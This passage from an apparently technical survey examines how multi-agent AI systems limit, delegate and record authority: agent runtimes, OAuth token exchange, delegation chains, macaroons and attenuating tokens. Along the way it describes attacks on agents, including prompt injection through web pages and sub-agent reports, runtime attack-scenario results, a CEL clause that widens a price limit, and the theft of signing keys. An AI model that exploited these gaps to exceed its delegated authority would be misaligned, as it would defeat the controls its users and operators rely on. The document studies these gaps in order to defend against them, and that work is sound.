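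The runtime charges each use to the agent's budget and to the budgets of all its ancestors, as the KeyKOS meters did. Before a model call, it reserves the maximum number of model tokens the call might need, and it corrects the figure afterwards. Budgets also cover tool calls, bytes and processor time. They do not cover money, so the runtime could enforce Ana's limit of 400,000 model tokens but not her limit of $1,500.

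Labels on data record how sensitive it is, whom it concerns and how far the system should trust it. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result takes the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust among them. If a flight agent combines Ana's passport number with text from a random web page, the result has high sensitivity and low trust.

An action goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

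```
the agent's process is live
AND it holds a capability for this action on this resource
AND the task ceiling permits the action
AND a policy or a person approves it
AND the budget covers it
AND it goes through one of the runtime's defined operations
```

Ana's approval cannot replace a missing capability, and having budget left does not authorise an action. Sending data out requires a separate check of the recipient's clearance against the data's labels. For some sensitive data, a person can approve one exact transfer to one recipient, and the approval expires once the agent uses it.

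When an agent starts a child, it passes authority explicitly and may keep or narrow each permission but never widen it. The child's manifest cannot exceed the parent's ceiling, and the child's usage counts against the parent's budget. Messages between the two keep their sensitivity labels, so a passport number stays marked as sensitive when the parent sends it through the child. Restoring an older saved copy of an agent doesn't bring back permissions the operator has since revoked.

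Some omissions still default to "allowed". If the operator writes no manifest, the runtime creates one from the permissions given at launch, and the operator can later grant more. Within a manifest, an empty list of permitted outside effects forbids all of them, but leaving the field out adds no restriction.

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 tasks with scripted actions, then removed individual protections and compared the results with simpler designs.

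| Version | Unauthorised effects among those carried out | Tasks that passed the safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 119 | 100% |
| No narrowing when an agent forks | 1 of 120 | 97.0% |
| No separation of agents' memory | 2 of 121 | 93.9% |
| Tools that ask for confirmation | 20 of 64 | 39.4% |
| Tools called directly | 20 of 29 | 39.4% |

The full runtime also refused no legitimate action. Removing the narrowing step let one unauthorised effect through, but that count depends on how many such cases Zhang put in the test, so it can't be used to estimate how often real agents would need the step. The simpler designs were deliberately basic and do not represent commercial products. In a smaller trial with a real model, all 12 runs were safe and successful. They covered four kinds of work, including repository maintenance and handling a refund in a browser. Zhang used only one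 model configuration and does not claim that the rates would hold elsewhere.

### The model as an untrusted user

Pirch and colleagues compare the language model to a user, the agent runtime to the kernel, and tools to system calls, whereas Zhang's system treats an agent as a process. They want the runtime to stay secure even when an attacker controls the model's output, just as a kernel has to protect the machine even when a phishing email has fooled the user.

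Pirch and colleagues conclude that developers could adopt some defences almost unchanged, including sandboxes and network filters, but that others need more adaptation. When a user chains several Unix programs together, each has its own memory and passes on only its output. The agents in the study put the results of every tool into one shared context, so a faulty or malicious tool can influence all the later ones. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs.

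In a case study, Pirch and colleagues tested four runtimes against 16 attack scenarios. With Qwen3.5, OpenClaw was vulnerable to all 16 and IronClaw to seven. Sandboxing worked well where developers had applied it thoroughly, but small gaps were enough to defeat it. The researchers argue that the choice of model makes little difference to many of the attacks. IronClaw's results support this, since they barely changed across models. OpenClaw's results support it less, since only five of the 16 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.5 when the researchers didn't adapt their prompts. A capable model can apparently make up for some of a runtime's weaknesses, though the researchers think more sophisticated attacks could have succeeded and had limited funds to try them.

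Their mapping has no entry for a sub-agent. If the model is a user, the orchestrator and the flight agent could be two users with separate permissions or one user with two windows open, with very different consequences. Zhang's version is more useful for delegation because processes have parents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The kernel receives requests in an exact form. To open a file, a process specifies a path and whether the file is for reading or writing. An agent, by contrast, may receive an instruction like "find Ana a flight", which leaves most details open. No kernel-like component can check whether that instruction conveys what Ana wanted. The runtime can check only the tool calls that follow.

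Even tool calls can hide other actions. Git, the program developers use to track versions of code, has options that can run other programs or send data to a new destination. Zhang therefore replaced free-form Git commands with a fixed set of operations. Agents cannot clone repositories, add new remote addresses or supply arbitrary options. Before changing anything, an agent must present a token from an earlier read, and the runtime checks that the repository has not changed since. This takes a lot of engineering for one tool, and an agent with separate permission to run other programs could still use Git directly.

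A precise command can also be unwanted. The command that deleted Shumer's home directory was precise and acted on files he owned, so an ordinary kernel would have allowed it.

The comparison is weakest on the separation of data from instructions. Processors can mark an area of memory as data so that nothing in it runs as code. Pirch and colleagues describe prompt injection as a harder version of the problem this solves, because current models cannot reliably separate instructions from other text. The contents of a file that a Unix parent reads from its child normally stay data unless the parent has a bug, whereas any sentence in a sub-agent's report might redirect the orchestrator that reads it. A hostile web page that the price-check agent visits could therefore affect the agents above it, even if no permission passes upwards. Zhang's labels can block certain actions that depend on poorly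 trusted data, but they do not stop such data from changing the model's plan, using up its budget or leading it to do harm within its permissions.

A kernel's control also ends at its own machine. It can stop a process and recover its memory, but it can't cancel a ticket that the process has bought. If Agent libOS crashes after sending a booking request and before receiving the reply, it records the outcome as unknown and does not resend the request automatically, since that might buy a second ticket. Once the carrier has Ana's passport number, Agent libOS can't control what the carrier does with it.

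The difficulty is greater when the sub-agent runs at another company. A Telescript permit could follow an agent because every host ran the same engine, but the orchestrator and an outside hotel agent may share no software that enforces limits on both. Programs on one machine can rely on the user ID that the kernel attaches to every process, but an airline's systems elsewhere cannot see that ID, so the flight agent has to bring proof of who sent it.

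## How can a tool tell on whose behalf a sub-agent acts?

The flight agent usually brings the airline a token as proof. If the token contains only Ana's name, the airline has no reason to think anyone else was involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports that services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own.

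### One name or two

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, call this arrangement impersonation and contrast it with delegation. Their document is a web standard from 2020, also known as RFC 8693. Under impersonation, the token identifies only Ana, and the service treats whoever presents it as Ana. Under delegation, the token identifies Ana as the person whose rights are in use and the flight agent as the party using them. The airline's log of the same change might read:

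```
impersonation:  14:02  ana  changed return date
delegation:     14:02  ana  changed return date  (actor: flight-agent)
```

If Ana later insists she never touched the booking, only the second log helps the airline find out what happened. The airline could also block the flight agent without locking Ana out of her account.

A server can limit impersonation by issuing a token that permits one search and expires within a minute, though the log will still not show which agent used it. Sharing a password is impersonation without such limits, and according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, people now commonly give agents their personal and work passwords. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. They expect companies to manage this for their own agents sooner than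 consumer services will, because an airline, for example, has little control over the agent a customer chooses and may not be able to tell it from the customer. They think people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

Many older services have nowhere to put a second name, so South suggests placing a gateway in front of them. The gateway reads a token with both names, records them, and sends the old service the single API key it expects. The company that runs the gateway can then trace the agent, but the old service still can't.

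### How OAuth issues and exchanges tokens

OAuth lets an app use a person's account without knowing the password. Ana's travel assistant sends her browser to an authorization server, which the airline trusts to issue tokens. She logs in there and approves a list of scopes, such as reading her bookings. The server then gives the assistant an access token to present with each request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools, now relies on OAuth, although South notes that its original design had no authentication.

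This procedure involves Ana and one app. Token exchange extends it to an app that passes work on. Suppose Ana's employer has negotiated fares that the airline shows only to authorised callers, so the price-check agent needs a token after all. The flight agent already has one, and the exchange works like this:

1. The price-check agent sends the authorization server a request with two tokens. The `subject_token` is the one the flight agent received, which shows that the rights in question are Ana's. The `actor_token` identifies the price-check agent itself. The request also specifies the airline's fare service as the target and `fares:read` as the scope.
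2. The server validates both tokens. It can also require the price-check agent to log in with its own credentials. The standard leaves this to each deployment but warns that, without it, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others.
3. The server applies its own policy and decides whether to issue a token and whether to put both names in it. If the request has no `actor_token`, the result can only be impersonation.
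4. The server returns the new token, usually with its lifetime. If the scope differs from what the agent requested, the server must state the difference.
5. The price-check agent presents the new token to the fare service.

An agent can easily request too much access in the first step. If a request lists several scopes and several services, it covers every scope at every service. A flight agent that needs to search a comparison site and book with an airline could therefore end up requesting permission to book at both.

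### The nested `act` claim

A claim is a named piece of information in a token. Delegation uses the `act` claim, short for actor, and each further handoff puts the existing `act` claim inside a new one. After three handoffs, the price-check agent's token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.travel.example",
  "aud": "https://fares.airline.example",
  "exp": 1792173600,
  "sub": "ana@travel.example",
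  "scope": "fares:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "price-check-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "flight-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "orchestrator"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub`, or subject, is Ana. The outermost `act` identifies the agent now acting, and the innermost identifies the orchestrator, which acted first. The other claims give the issuer, the service that may accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. Here the token expires at 18:00 UTC on 16 October 2026, as in the flight agent's delegation record.

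A related claim, `may_act`, identifies in advance who may act for the user. If Ana's original token contains `"may_act": {"sub": "orchestrator"}`, the authorization server can refuse an exchange by any other agent. The claim holds only an identity, so it can't give the orchestrator a separate deadline or a spending limit. It also works better for agents the issuer already knows about than for a helper the flight agent started a minute ago.

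Jones and colleagues' standard requires the fare service to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors in the `act` history are "informational only". Suppose the airline has banned the orchestrator after a fraud case. It can log that the orchestrator appears two levels down and investigate, but under the standard it can't refuse the price-check agent for that reason. The airline therefore doesn't have to know every agent on the travel platform, but it must rely on the authorization server to have vetted them.

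Recording the chain doesn't limit what the agents in it can do either. If the server had given the price-check agent the scope `bookings:write`, the agent could buy tickets, and the three nested names would be the same and still accurate. The limits are the scope, the permitted service and the expiry time, which the server sets anew at each exchange. Jones and colleagues suggest narrow scopes and short lifetimes, but they don't require the new token to allow less than the old one. In both of their full worked examples, the scope stays the same.

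### What newer proposals add

Several proposals aim to put more into the record than a list of names.

| Record | Who signs it | Limits it can contain | The user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| `act` claim | The authorization server, as part of the token | None of its own | Approves the first app |
| Delegation token | The user | Scope, expiry, summary of the goal | Signs the token |
| `delegation_chain` claim | The authorization server, and preferably the delegating agent | Scope or a detailed policy for each hop | May have to approve a new hop |
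| Delegation receipt | The user, with an orchestrator's signature linking any receipt below | Permitted and forbidden actions, time window | Signs before the agent starts |

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes the delegation token, which extends OAuth. Ana, as the user, signs the token, so a service can check what she approved without relying on a server's record of it. The `act` claim does not give the service this signed evidence of her approval.

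Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, concentrate on the handoffs after that. They work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, and they identify three gaps in `act`: it doesn't record the limits at each hop, the authorization server writes it without any confirmation from the delegating agent, and it has no step for asking the user. They propose a second claim, `delegation_chain`, with one entry for each hop. In simplified form, the latest entry in Ana's case might be:

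```
delegator:   flight agent
delegatee:   price-check agent
time:        12 October 2026, 09:14 UTC
scope:       fares:read
summary:     compare Madrid-Oslo fares
signatures:  flight agent; authorization server
```

Before the server signs, it must confirm that the flight agent's token is valid and permits delegation, that the new scope is no wider than the flight agent's own, and that the price-check agent is authentic and active. Token exchange does not require this limit on scope. The entries also show the airline how much each agent narrowed the scope, whereas previously it saw only the final scope.

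Much of the added value depends on optional fields. In the minimal version of an entry, the scope appears only in the token's ordinary `scope` claim, so an auditor looking at a three-hop chain of such entries would again see only the last scope. The delegating agent's signature is recommended but not required. Liu and colleagues want it partly to prevent an attacker who takes over the authorization server from inventing a handoff. But the attacker could leave the signature out, so the protection works only at services that reject entries without it.

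The server can involve the user by replying to an exchange request with `interaction_required` and a web address. Ana opens the page, sees which agent would receive what, and approves or refuses. The flight agent then repeats its request. Liu and colleagues recommend this step for an agent that Ana hasn't authorised before, for risky actions such as payments, and for handoffs to another organisation.

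This would be tiresome if applied strictly, because Ana might have to approve the flight, hotel and price-check agents before seeing a single fare. South expects users to face thousands of such requests as agents multiply and to start approving them by reflex. Fisher and Galluzzo compare the effect to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one. The draft allows standing approvals, so Ana could agree once to let the flight agent pass fare searches to any agent the travel platform runs. That seems more workable for low-risk steps, but a broad approval also lets through agents she has never heard of.

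The draft covers only chains in a single line. Liu and colleagues leave to future work the case where two chains meet, as they would if the flight agent and the hotel agent both used the same currency-conversion agent for one combined quote.

### Signed receipts

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, focuses more on the operator. With OAuth, the airline can tell that Ana gave the travel assistant some access, but not whether the operator's instructions to the assistant match what she agreed to.

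In Nelson's scheme, Ana signs a receipt before the agent does anything. The receipt lists permitted and denied actions in a structured form, with no natural language, along with a time window and prohibitions that the operator cannot override. It also contains a hash of the operator's instructions, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The software publishes the receipt to a log that allows additions but no deletions. If the operator later adds "prefer our partner airlines" to its instructions, their hash will no longer match the one in the receipt, so Ana or a regulator can show that the text changed after she signed.

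A receipt can also contain a fingerprint of the model and its settings. A sub-agent's new receipt refers to the parent agent's receipt, and a verifier checks that the new receipt's scope fits within the parent's.

The scheme would flag harmless edits as well as harmful ones. If the company corrects a typo in its instructions, the fingerprint changes, and somebody has to decide whether Ana must sign again. Nelson also proposes a trial run to help users who can't predict which permissions an agent will need. The agent simulates the task without real access, and the software turns its attempts into a draft list of permissions for the user to review. This is a sensible way to start a list, but the draft includes only what the agent tried in that run. Nelson is the sole author and represents Authproof, which offers a hosted service for the protocol, so the claims of novelty need independent checking.

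### Which program, and for whom?

All these records depend on the service recognising the agents in them. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, makes this possible. The system that runs the price-check agent examines it and issues a short-lived cryptographic identity, which is replaced automatically, so the agent can prove which program it is without storing a permanent key. The identity doesn't show that the agent is working for Ana, so the `act` claim is still needed. South would add details such as the model and its version, because two agents with the same code may behave differently with different models. Booth and colleagues ask whether this information should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

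Transaction tokens carry the details of one original request, including the user's identity, through all the internal services that help to answer it. NIST lists them among the emerging specifications that could help ensure that authority shrinks as programs delegate it.

### Crossing between organisations

South considers OAuth adequate when an agent uses several tools within one company. The company's server can identify the staff and the agents, and every tool trusts it. The difficulties begin when the orchestrator delegates work to a hotel agent that another company runs. SPIFFE doesn't naturally cover this case, because it relies on control of the machines where the software runs, and the hotel company can't inspect the travel platform's machines.

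A name alone may also fail to identify an agent, since two companies could each have one called `price-check-agent`. Jones and colleagues note that a service may therefore need both the issuer and the subject to identify an actor. MCP has allowed any program to register with a server automatically and receive an identifier, and South points out that this produces clients with no link to an accountable person or company. Microsoft, Okta and others now sell identity systems for agents, but South finds that these systems have limited interoperability.

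Identity chaining, an approach under development for OAuth, uses an authorization server at each company. The orchestrator asks the travel platform's server for a signed grant addressed to the hotel company's server. It presents the grant to that server, which checks it and issues a token for the hotel company's services. The servers may add, change or drop claims, and the specification doesn't define how to represent the result. Liu and colleagues propose `delegation_chain` as a format, so that the hotel company can see the earlier limits and who confirmed them. The hotel company still has to trust the travel platform's server to some degree, and no token format can establish that trust.

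The chain of authorisation can also break at the last step. When an agent calls a tool through an MCP server, that server often has to make its own request to the final service, such as the airline. South reports that MCP doesn't yet fully standardise how the server logs in to that service, so developers often write their own solutions. If the server uses one company-wide key, the airline can identify only the company, even if the agents carefully recorded the earlier steps.

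### Long chains and privacy

Each hop lengthens the record, which the agent sends in its token with every request. A `delegation_chain` entry can contain two signatures and a detailed policy, so the chain grows faster than a list of names would. Each hop also needs a round trip to the authorization server, although some token formats let the holder narrow a copy's permissions without contacting anyone. Liu and colleagues let the server set a maximum chain depth but don't require one.

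A longer chain can also expose more private information. The fare service needs to verify that the price-check agent may see the employer's fares, but the full chain could also reveal Ana's name, which company arranges her travel, and how that company divides up its work. A detailed policy for an earlier hop might reveal her budget, which an airline could use when setting a price. Jones and colleagues recommend including the minimum data necessary and, in some cases, only a pseudonym for the user.

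*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six profiles, including ones that show a service the full chain, part of it, or only the current actor. If only the current actor is shown, the fare service would see `price-check-agent` and nothing about the orchestrator, whose identity it can't use for access decisions under RFC 8693 anyway. An investigator would then need the authorization server's records to reconstruct the rest of the chain, which is reasonable if the server keeps them and its operator will share them after an incident. A field in the `delegation_chain` draft could help. It contains an opaque reference to the user's original consent, which an auditor can look up without the details being shown to every service.

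### Revoking one link

If Ana cancels the flight agent's authority, the price-check agent should lose its authority too, since it has none of its own. The hotel agent should be able to continue. Cancelling everything below a link is called cascade revocation.

Jones and colleagues treat token exchange as a one-time event that, by default, doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. They say it may be desirable to pass a revocation of the old token on to the new one, but they leave that to each implementation. In their worked example of delegation, the new token expires about 59 minutes after the old one.

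To cascade a revocation, the server has to record which token came from which, and the services have to be told that a token is no longer valid. Keeping the record mostly takes storage, but informing the services is harder. The appeal of a signed token is that the airline can verify it with a public key, without contacting the issuer, and a revoked token still passes that check. The airline could ask the issuer about each token before accepting it, but then every request would take longer, a fault at the issuer would stop all bookings, and the issuer could see everything the agents do.

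Developers therefore often rely on short expiry times. If the price-check agent receives a five-minute token at 9:58 and Ana cancels the flight agent at 10:00, the fare service will accept the token until 10:03. It would accept a one-hour token until 10:58. The server only has to refuse the next request for a token, without informing anyone.

This works only if the server does refuse. If it ignores Ana's cancellation and starts a fresh five minutes at every exchange, an agent could keep its access by exchanging each token just before it expires. Liu and colleagues require the server to confirm that the delegating agent's token has not been revoked. This prevents new handoffs after a cancellation, but tokens the server has already issued remain usable until they expire. Short lifetimes are also a problem for tasks that run for hours, because the agent may have to renew its access while Ana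 is asleep. A long-lived renewal credential would solve that problem but bring back much of the original risk.

The acceptable delay depends on the action. Three more minutes of fare searches would do Ana no harm, but an agent could buy a ticket in that time. Nelson's receipts can include a field that forbids a verifier from accepting the receipt offline. The price-check agent's receipt could omit this field, while the flight agent's receipt for the purchase could include it to require a live check.

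Cancelling a compromised agent's tokens may not be enough, since the agent might log in again and get new ones. South recommends deleting the agent's identity and passing the deletion on to every connected system.

### What is a standard and what is a draft

RFC 8693 is an official Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes OAuth. Most of the additions are drafts, which anyone may submit and which have no official standing unless an IETF working group adopts them. The file name usually shows whether a draft has been adopted, because adopted drafts begin with `draft-ietf` and individual ones with an author's name or another label.

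| Proposal | Status of the version described |
|---|---|
| Token exchange, with `act` and `may_act` | Proposed Standard |
| Identity chaining; transaction tokens | Working-group drafts |
| `delegation_chain` (Liu and colleagues) | Individual draft, expires 8 December 2026 |
| Actor-chain profiles (Prasad and colleagues) | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 |
| Delegation receipts (Nelson) | Individual draft, expires 15 December 2026 |

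The "Standards Track" label on an individual draft reflects only what its authors hope for. The drafts also overlap. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual draft from April, McGuinness (2026) complains that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. Two months later, Liu et al. and Prasad et al. each proposed an extension of the same `act` mechanism. Authors from Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and Telefónica contributed to the Prasad draft, so large companies evidently want a solution. Still, a developer who picks one of these formats today may have to replace it.

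NIST is at an earlier stage. Comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues closed on 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference listing, reports more than 600 formal responses and still calls the project "planned". NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, but has yet to publish a draft project description. The project would concentrate on agents inside companies and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. A company can already use token exchange for its own agents and tools, but Ana's trip involves an airline and a hotel, so it depends on arrangements between companies, which are less settled.

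### A valid chain for the wrong flight

Even a complete and correctly signed chain shows only that authority passed from Ana to the agent now acting, and perhaps within what limits. South notes that traditional software receives clear signals such as button clicks, whereas an agent may have to infer what the user has authorised from a forwarded email or a scanned invoice with a voice message. If the agent makes a mistake here, it does so before any token exists, and every later signature will apply to the mistaken authorisation.

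The added signatures don't change this. The flight agent's signature on a handoff shows that software with the flight agent's key approved it. The signature is just as valid if a sentence planted on a web page caused the model to make the handoff. A matching fingerprint in Nelson's receipt shows that the operator's instructions are the ones Ana signed for, but the model may have misread them.

Ana needs to fly out on 9 November. If the orchestrator writes 10 November when it starts the flight agent, the flight agent can buy a ticket for the 10th with a valid token, within its scope and under budget, and the airline will find nothing wrong with the chain of authorisation.

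## How are permissions and rules narrowed at each hop?

No check on authority could catch the orchestrator's mistake of writing the wrong date. Such checks can still limit the damage a mistaken agent does, if each agent passes on only the authority the next one needs. Security engineers call this narrowing, or attenuation.

### The narrowing rule

Permissions and prohibitions combine in opposite ways when a task passes from parent to child:

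```
child may do       =  parent's permissions   ∩  what the subtask needs
child must not do  =  parent's prohibitions  ∪  any new prohibitions
child's expiry     =  parent's expiry, or earlier
```

The symbol ∩ (intersection) keeps only what is in both sets, and ∪ (union) keeps everything that is in either.

The flight agent may search for flights, book one return flight and start sub-agents for search. It gives the price-check agent only permission to search for flights, because comparing fares requires nothing else. Some sites sell flights and hotels as packages, so the price-check agent might also ask to search for hotels. The flight agent doesn't have that permission, so it can't pass it on and would have to ask the orchestrator for it.

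Prohibitions accumulate across handoffs. If Ana's employer bans two airlines and the flight agent adds a third, the price-check agent has to avoid all three. Ana's rule against buying non-refundable fares without her approval works the same way. A sub-agent that could book flights but wasn't bound by this rule would have more authority than its parent, even if it had fewer tools. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, calls such rules "floor conditions". Each handoff may tighten them or leave them unchanged, and the service that receives a request checks every handoff in the chain.

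Suppose the price-check agent finds a $612 fare marked "last seat" and calls the booking tool. The checking code finds no booking permission and rejects the call. The agent can still report the fare to the flight agent, which is allowed to book.

Two chains of authorisation can meet at one agent, such as a currency-conversion agent that the flight and hotel agents share. That agent should use only the authority that came with the request it is handling. If it combined the authority from both chains, a request from the hotel agent could use the flight agent's permissions.

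Code can check that a child's permissions fit inside its parent's, but it can't independently determine what the subtask needs. A parent that hands over all its permissions passes this check without limiting them to what the subtask needs.

### Building a macaroon

In token exchange, the authorization server issues a new token at every handoff. Niyikiza writes in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (2026) that this is impractical for agents that make many calls in quick succession, work across organisations or have an unreliable connection. The holder of a macaroon, a token format from 2014, can narrow the token's permissions without contacting anyone.

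Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key and a text into a short tag. Anyone with the key can compute the tag. Without the key, nobody can produce the right tag for a new text, and nobody can work backwards from a tag to the key. A macaroon uses each tag as the key for the next one:

```
t0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 7391")              airline
t1 = HMAC(t0, "route = MAD-OSL")            orchestrator
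t2 = HMAC(t1, "action = search")            flight agent
t3 = HMAC(t2, "before 12 Oct, 10:00 UTC")   flight agent
```

1. The airline has a secret key, K. It gives the orchestrator an identifier and the tag `t0`.
2. The orchestrator adds a restriction, known as a caveat, that limits the macaroon to Ana's route. It computes `t1` and sends the flight agent the identifier, the caveat and `t1`. It does not send `t0`.
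3. The flight agent adds two more caveats and sends the price-check agent the identifier, all three caveats and `t3`.
4. The price-check agent presents these to the airline. The airline starts from K, recomputes each tag in order and compares its result with `t3`. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

The price-check agent would need `t1` to build a chain without the caveat "action = search". It received only `t3` and can't compute `t1` from it. It can add a fourth caveat, because that requires only `t3`.

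The airline requires every caveat to hold, so adding one can only reduce what the macaroon allows, and nobody has to prove that the result is narrower. Caveats can therefore be free-form conditions, as long as the airline can evaluate them.

The main drawback is that the airline needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also create one. If a separate fare service had to check it, the airline would have to share K or answer a query for each request. Anyone who has a copy of a macaroon in this basic form can use it.

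### Biscuit and attenuating tokens

Biscuit, a later format, also lets holders add restrictions offline, but it uses public-key signatures instead of a shared secret. The airline signs the first block of data, and each holder can add a signed block of restrictions. A fare service can check the whole token with the airline's public key, which it can't use to create tokens. Developers write Biscuit's rules in a variant of Datalog, a logic language, so any service that checks a token has to run a logic engine.

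Niyikiza proposes attenuating authorization tokens, which also use public keys but limit restrictions to a set of defined types. Each token lists the tools its holder may use and the values it may give them. In simplified form:

```
                 flight agent            price-check agent
search_flights   route: MAD-OSL          route: MAD-OSL
book_flight      price_usd: up to 900    (absent)
                 refundable: true
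expires          16 Oct, 18:00 UTC       12 Oct, 10:00 UTC
depth            1 of at most 2          2 of at most 2
```

The flight agent creates and signs the second token itself. When the price-check agent calls the fare service, it sends the whole chain of tokens, starting with the orchestrator's. The fare service needs only the public key of the authorization server that issued the first token. It checks six rules, which the draft calls invariants:

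| Invariant | What must hold | In the price-check agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| I1, delegation authority | The parent token's holder signed the child token | The signature comes from the flight agent's key |
| I2, depth | The child is exactly one level deeper, and no deeper than the maximum | It is at the maximum, so it cannot pass the token on |
| I3, lifetime | The child expires no later than its parent | It expires four days earlier |
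| I4, capability | The child has no extra tools, and its argument limits are at least as strict | It has search only, on the same route |
| I5, linkage | The child contains a hash of its parent | Nobody can substitute a parent with looser limits |
| I6, possession | Whoever presents the chain proves that they have the last token's private key | A copied token is useless without the key |

The narrowing comes from the fourth invariant. Most of the others ensure that the fare service compares the right tokens and deals with the right agent. A holder can lower the maximum depth but never raise it, so the first issuer can cap the number of handoffs.

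For the sixth, the agent signs each tool call, including the tool's name and arguments, with its private key. Agents' tokens can pass through model inputs, tool results and messages, where other programs may see them, so it would be risky to accept a token from anyone who has a copy. Niyikiza suggests accepting a signed call only within about 30 seconds of its creation. An attacker could still send the same call twice within that window, so for a purchase, the service must keep a record of the calls it has accepted. If the service runs on several machines, they must share that record. The check is fully offline only for calls that are harmless to repeat, such as searches.

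The draft leaves out the usual claim that identifies the user, so the fare service still needs something like the `act` record to connect the call with Ana. The chain also has the same privacy problem as other long records. The service verifies every token in it, so it can read the flight agent's $900 limit.

The March version had one kind of token for delegating and another for calling tools, and moving from one to the other required a new key. In the June revision, Niyikiza drops the distinction, and a token's role depends on its position in the chain. The flight agent can now use the same token to search and to create the price-check agent's token. This is simpler, but the token format no longer separates agents that plan from agents that act.

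### The June 2026 mailing-list exchange

Niyikiza announced the revised draft on the OAuth working group's mailing list on 15 June, and Neil Madden asked there why it didn't just use macaroons. Niyikiza, who signs the reply as Niki (2026), answered that the tokens are meant to cross organisational boundaries, where the service that checks a token often didn't issue it and shouldn't need a shared secret or a call back to the issuer.

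Madden's second, more serious objection was that Niyikiza's design gives a sub-agent broader tokens than its own. When a holder adds a caveat to a macaroon, the new tag replaces the old one, so the recipient never gets the broader version. But in Niyikiza's design, the price-check agent must present the whole chain, so it receives its parent's token and the orchestrator's too. Madden asked what would stop it from using one of those instead.

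In reply, Niyikiza pointed out that each token is tied to its holder's private key. The price-check agent has the flight agent's token but not its key, so it can't sign a call that uses that token. The parent token stays valid by design, because an orchestrator often creates several narrow tokens for different sub-agents and continues its own work. An agent using macaroons can do the same by keeping a copy of the earlier macaroon. But Niyikiza conceded that the design lacks the protection macaroons get from replacing the tag, and promised to add the comparison to the draft.

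The answer is sound if each agent's key is private. The protocol assumes this, but it may not be true when the agents share a computer. Li and colleagues found that a user's other processes could read environment variables. If developers stored signing keys there, the price-check agent could take the flight agent's key and use the broader token it had already received. With macaroons, it would have to steal the broader macaroon. Macaroons may therefore be the better choice for sub-agents on one machine that call a single service, while public-key chains are more useful for a trip that involves both an airline and a hotel.

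### Proving that one rule is narrower than another

When a child's token replaces its parent's limits with new ones, the checking service has to compare the two sets. A child's limit is narrower than or equal to its parent's if every value it accepts also satisfies the parent's limit. This is easy to check for prices, since any price up to $700 is also within a $900 limit, and for lists, such as when a child may choose from three of its parent's five permitted airlines.

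Free-form rules such as regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text, are harder to compare because two very different expressions can match the same texts. Niyikiza therefore requires a comparison method that always finishes, gives the same answer in every implementation and never accepts a wider limit as narrower, which would give a child extra authority. The method may reject a limit that really is narrower, which can inconvenience users.

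In practice, the draft compares the form of many rules instead of working out their meaning:

| Parent's limit | Child's limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Route matches `MAD-*` | Route matches `MAD-O*` | Yes, the child's fixed part extends the parent's |
| A regular expression | A different expression | No, even if it matches fewer texts |
| Airline is `not_one_of` A, B | Airline is `not_one_of` A, B, C | Yes, the list of exclusions only grew |
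| `not` (`one_of` A, B) | `not` (`one_of` A, B, C) | No, a `not` rule must stay identical |

The last two rows express the same ban in two forms, but a child can add to it only in the first. An orchestrator that uses the second form has to get a new token from the original issuer if a sub-agent needs a longer list.

Small details of notation can also create a security hole. The draft permits conditions in CEL, a language for short logical tests. Suppose the parent's condition is `price <= 900`. The child may add a clause only in this form:

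```
accepted:  (price <= 900) && (cabin == "economy")
rejected:  (price <= 900) && cabin == "economy" || true
```

The second line also starts with the parent's condition. But CEL evaluates `&&` (and) before `||` (or), so the line is true whenever either side of the `||` is true. The right side is always true, so the line would allow a fare at any price. To prevent this, the draft requires brackets around every added clause, and the checker counts brackets without interpreting the condition.

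Adding a restriction can make a token invalid. Once a token restricts one argument of a tool, the service rejects calls that contain any argument the token doesn't list. The flight agent's token lists only the route for searches, so a search that specifies a cabin would fail. The flight agent also can't give the price-check agent a token limited to economy searches. To allow that, the orchestrator would have had to list the cabin from the start and accept any value for it. Developers therefore have to anticipate which arguments later agents may need to restrict.

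For the comparison to work, the parent's and child's permissions must also refer to the same tool. If the airline changes `book_flight` so that it adds insurance by default, a child with an unchanged permission can do something its parent never intended to allow. Niyikiza recommends putting a version number or a fingerprint in the tool's name.

### Governance rules and the operator's ceiling

An operator may want some of its rules to apply whatever a user requests. Surapani and colleagues note that an operator may offer tools that a particular user isn't entitled to use. An agent therefore needs permission from both the operator and the user.

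Rampalli (2026), in *PEDIGREE*, an individual draft from April, proposes two separate policies. A mandate specifies what a particular agent may do, and each parent narrows it for its children. A ceiling specifies what the operator allows any of its agents to do. Every action needs the approval of both:

```
allow = mandate permits action AND ceiling permits action
```

If the travel platform allows bookings only with approved airlines, the result for Ana's agents would be:

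| Action | Mandate | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-check agent searches fares | Permits | Permits | Allowed |
| Price-check agent books an approved airline | Refuses | Permits | Refused |
| Flight agent books an unapproved airline | Permits | Refuses | Refused |

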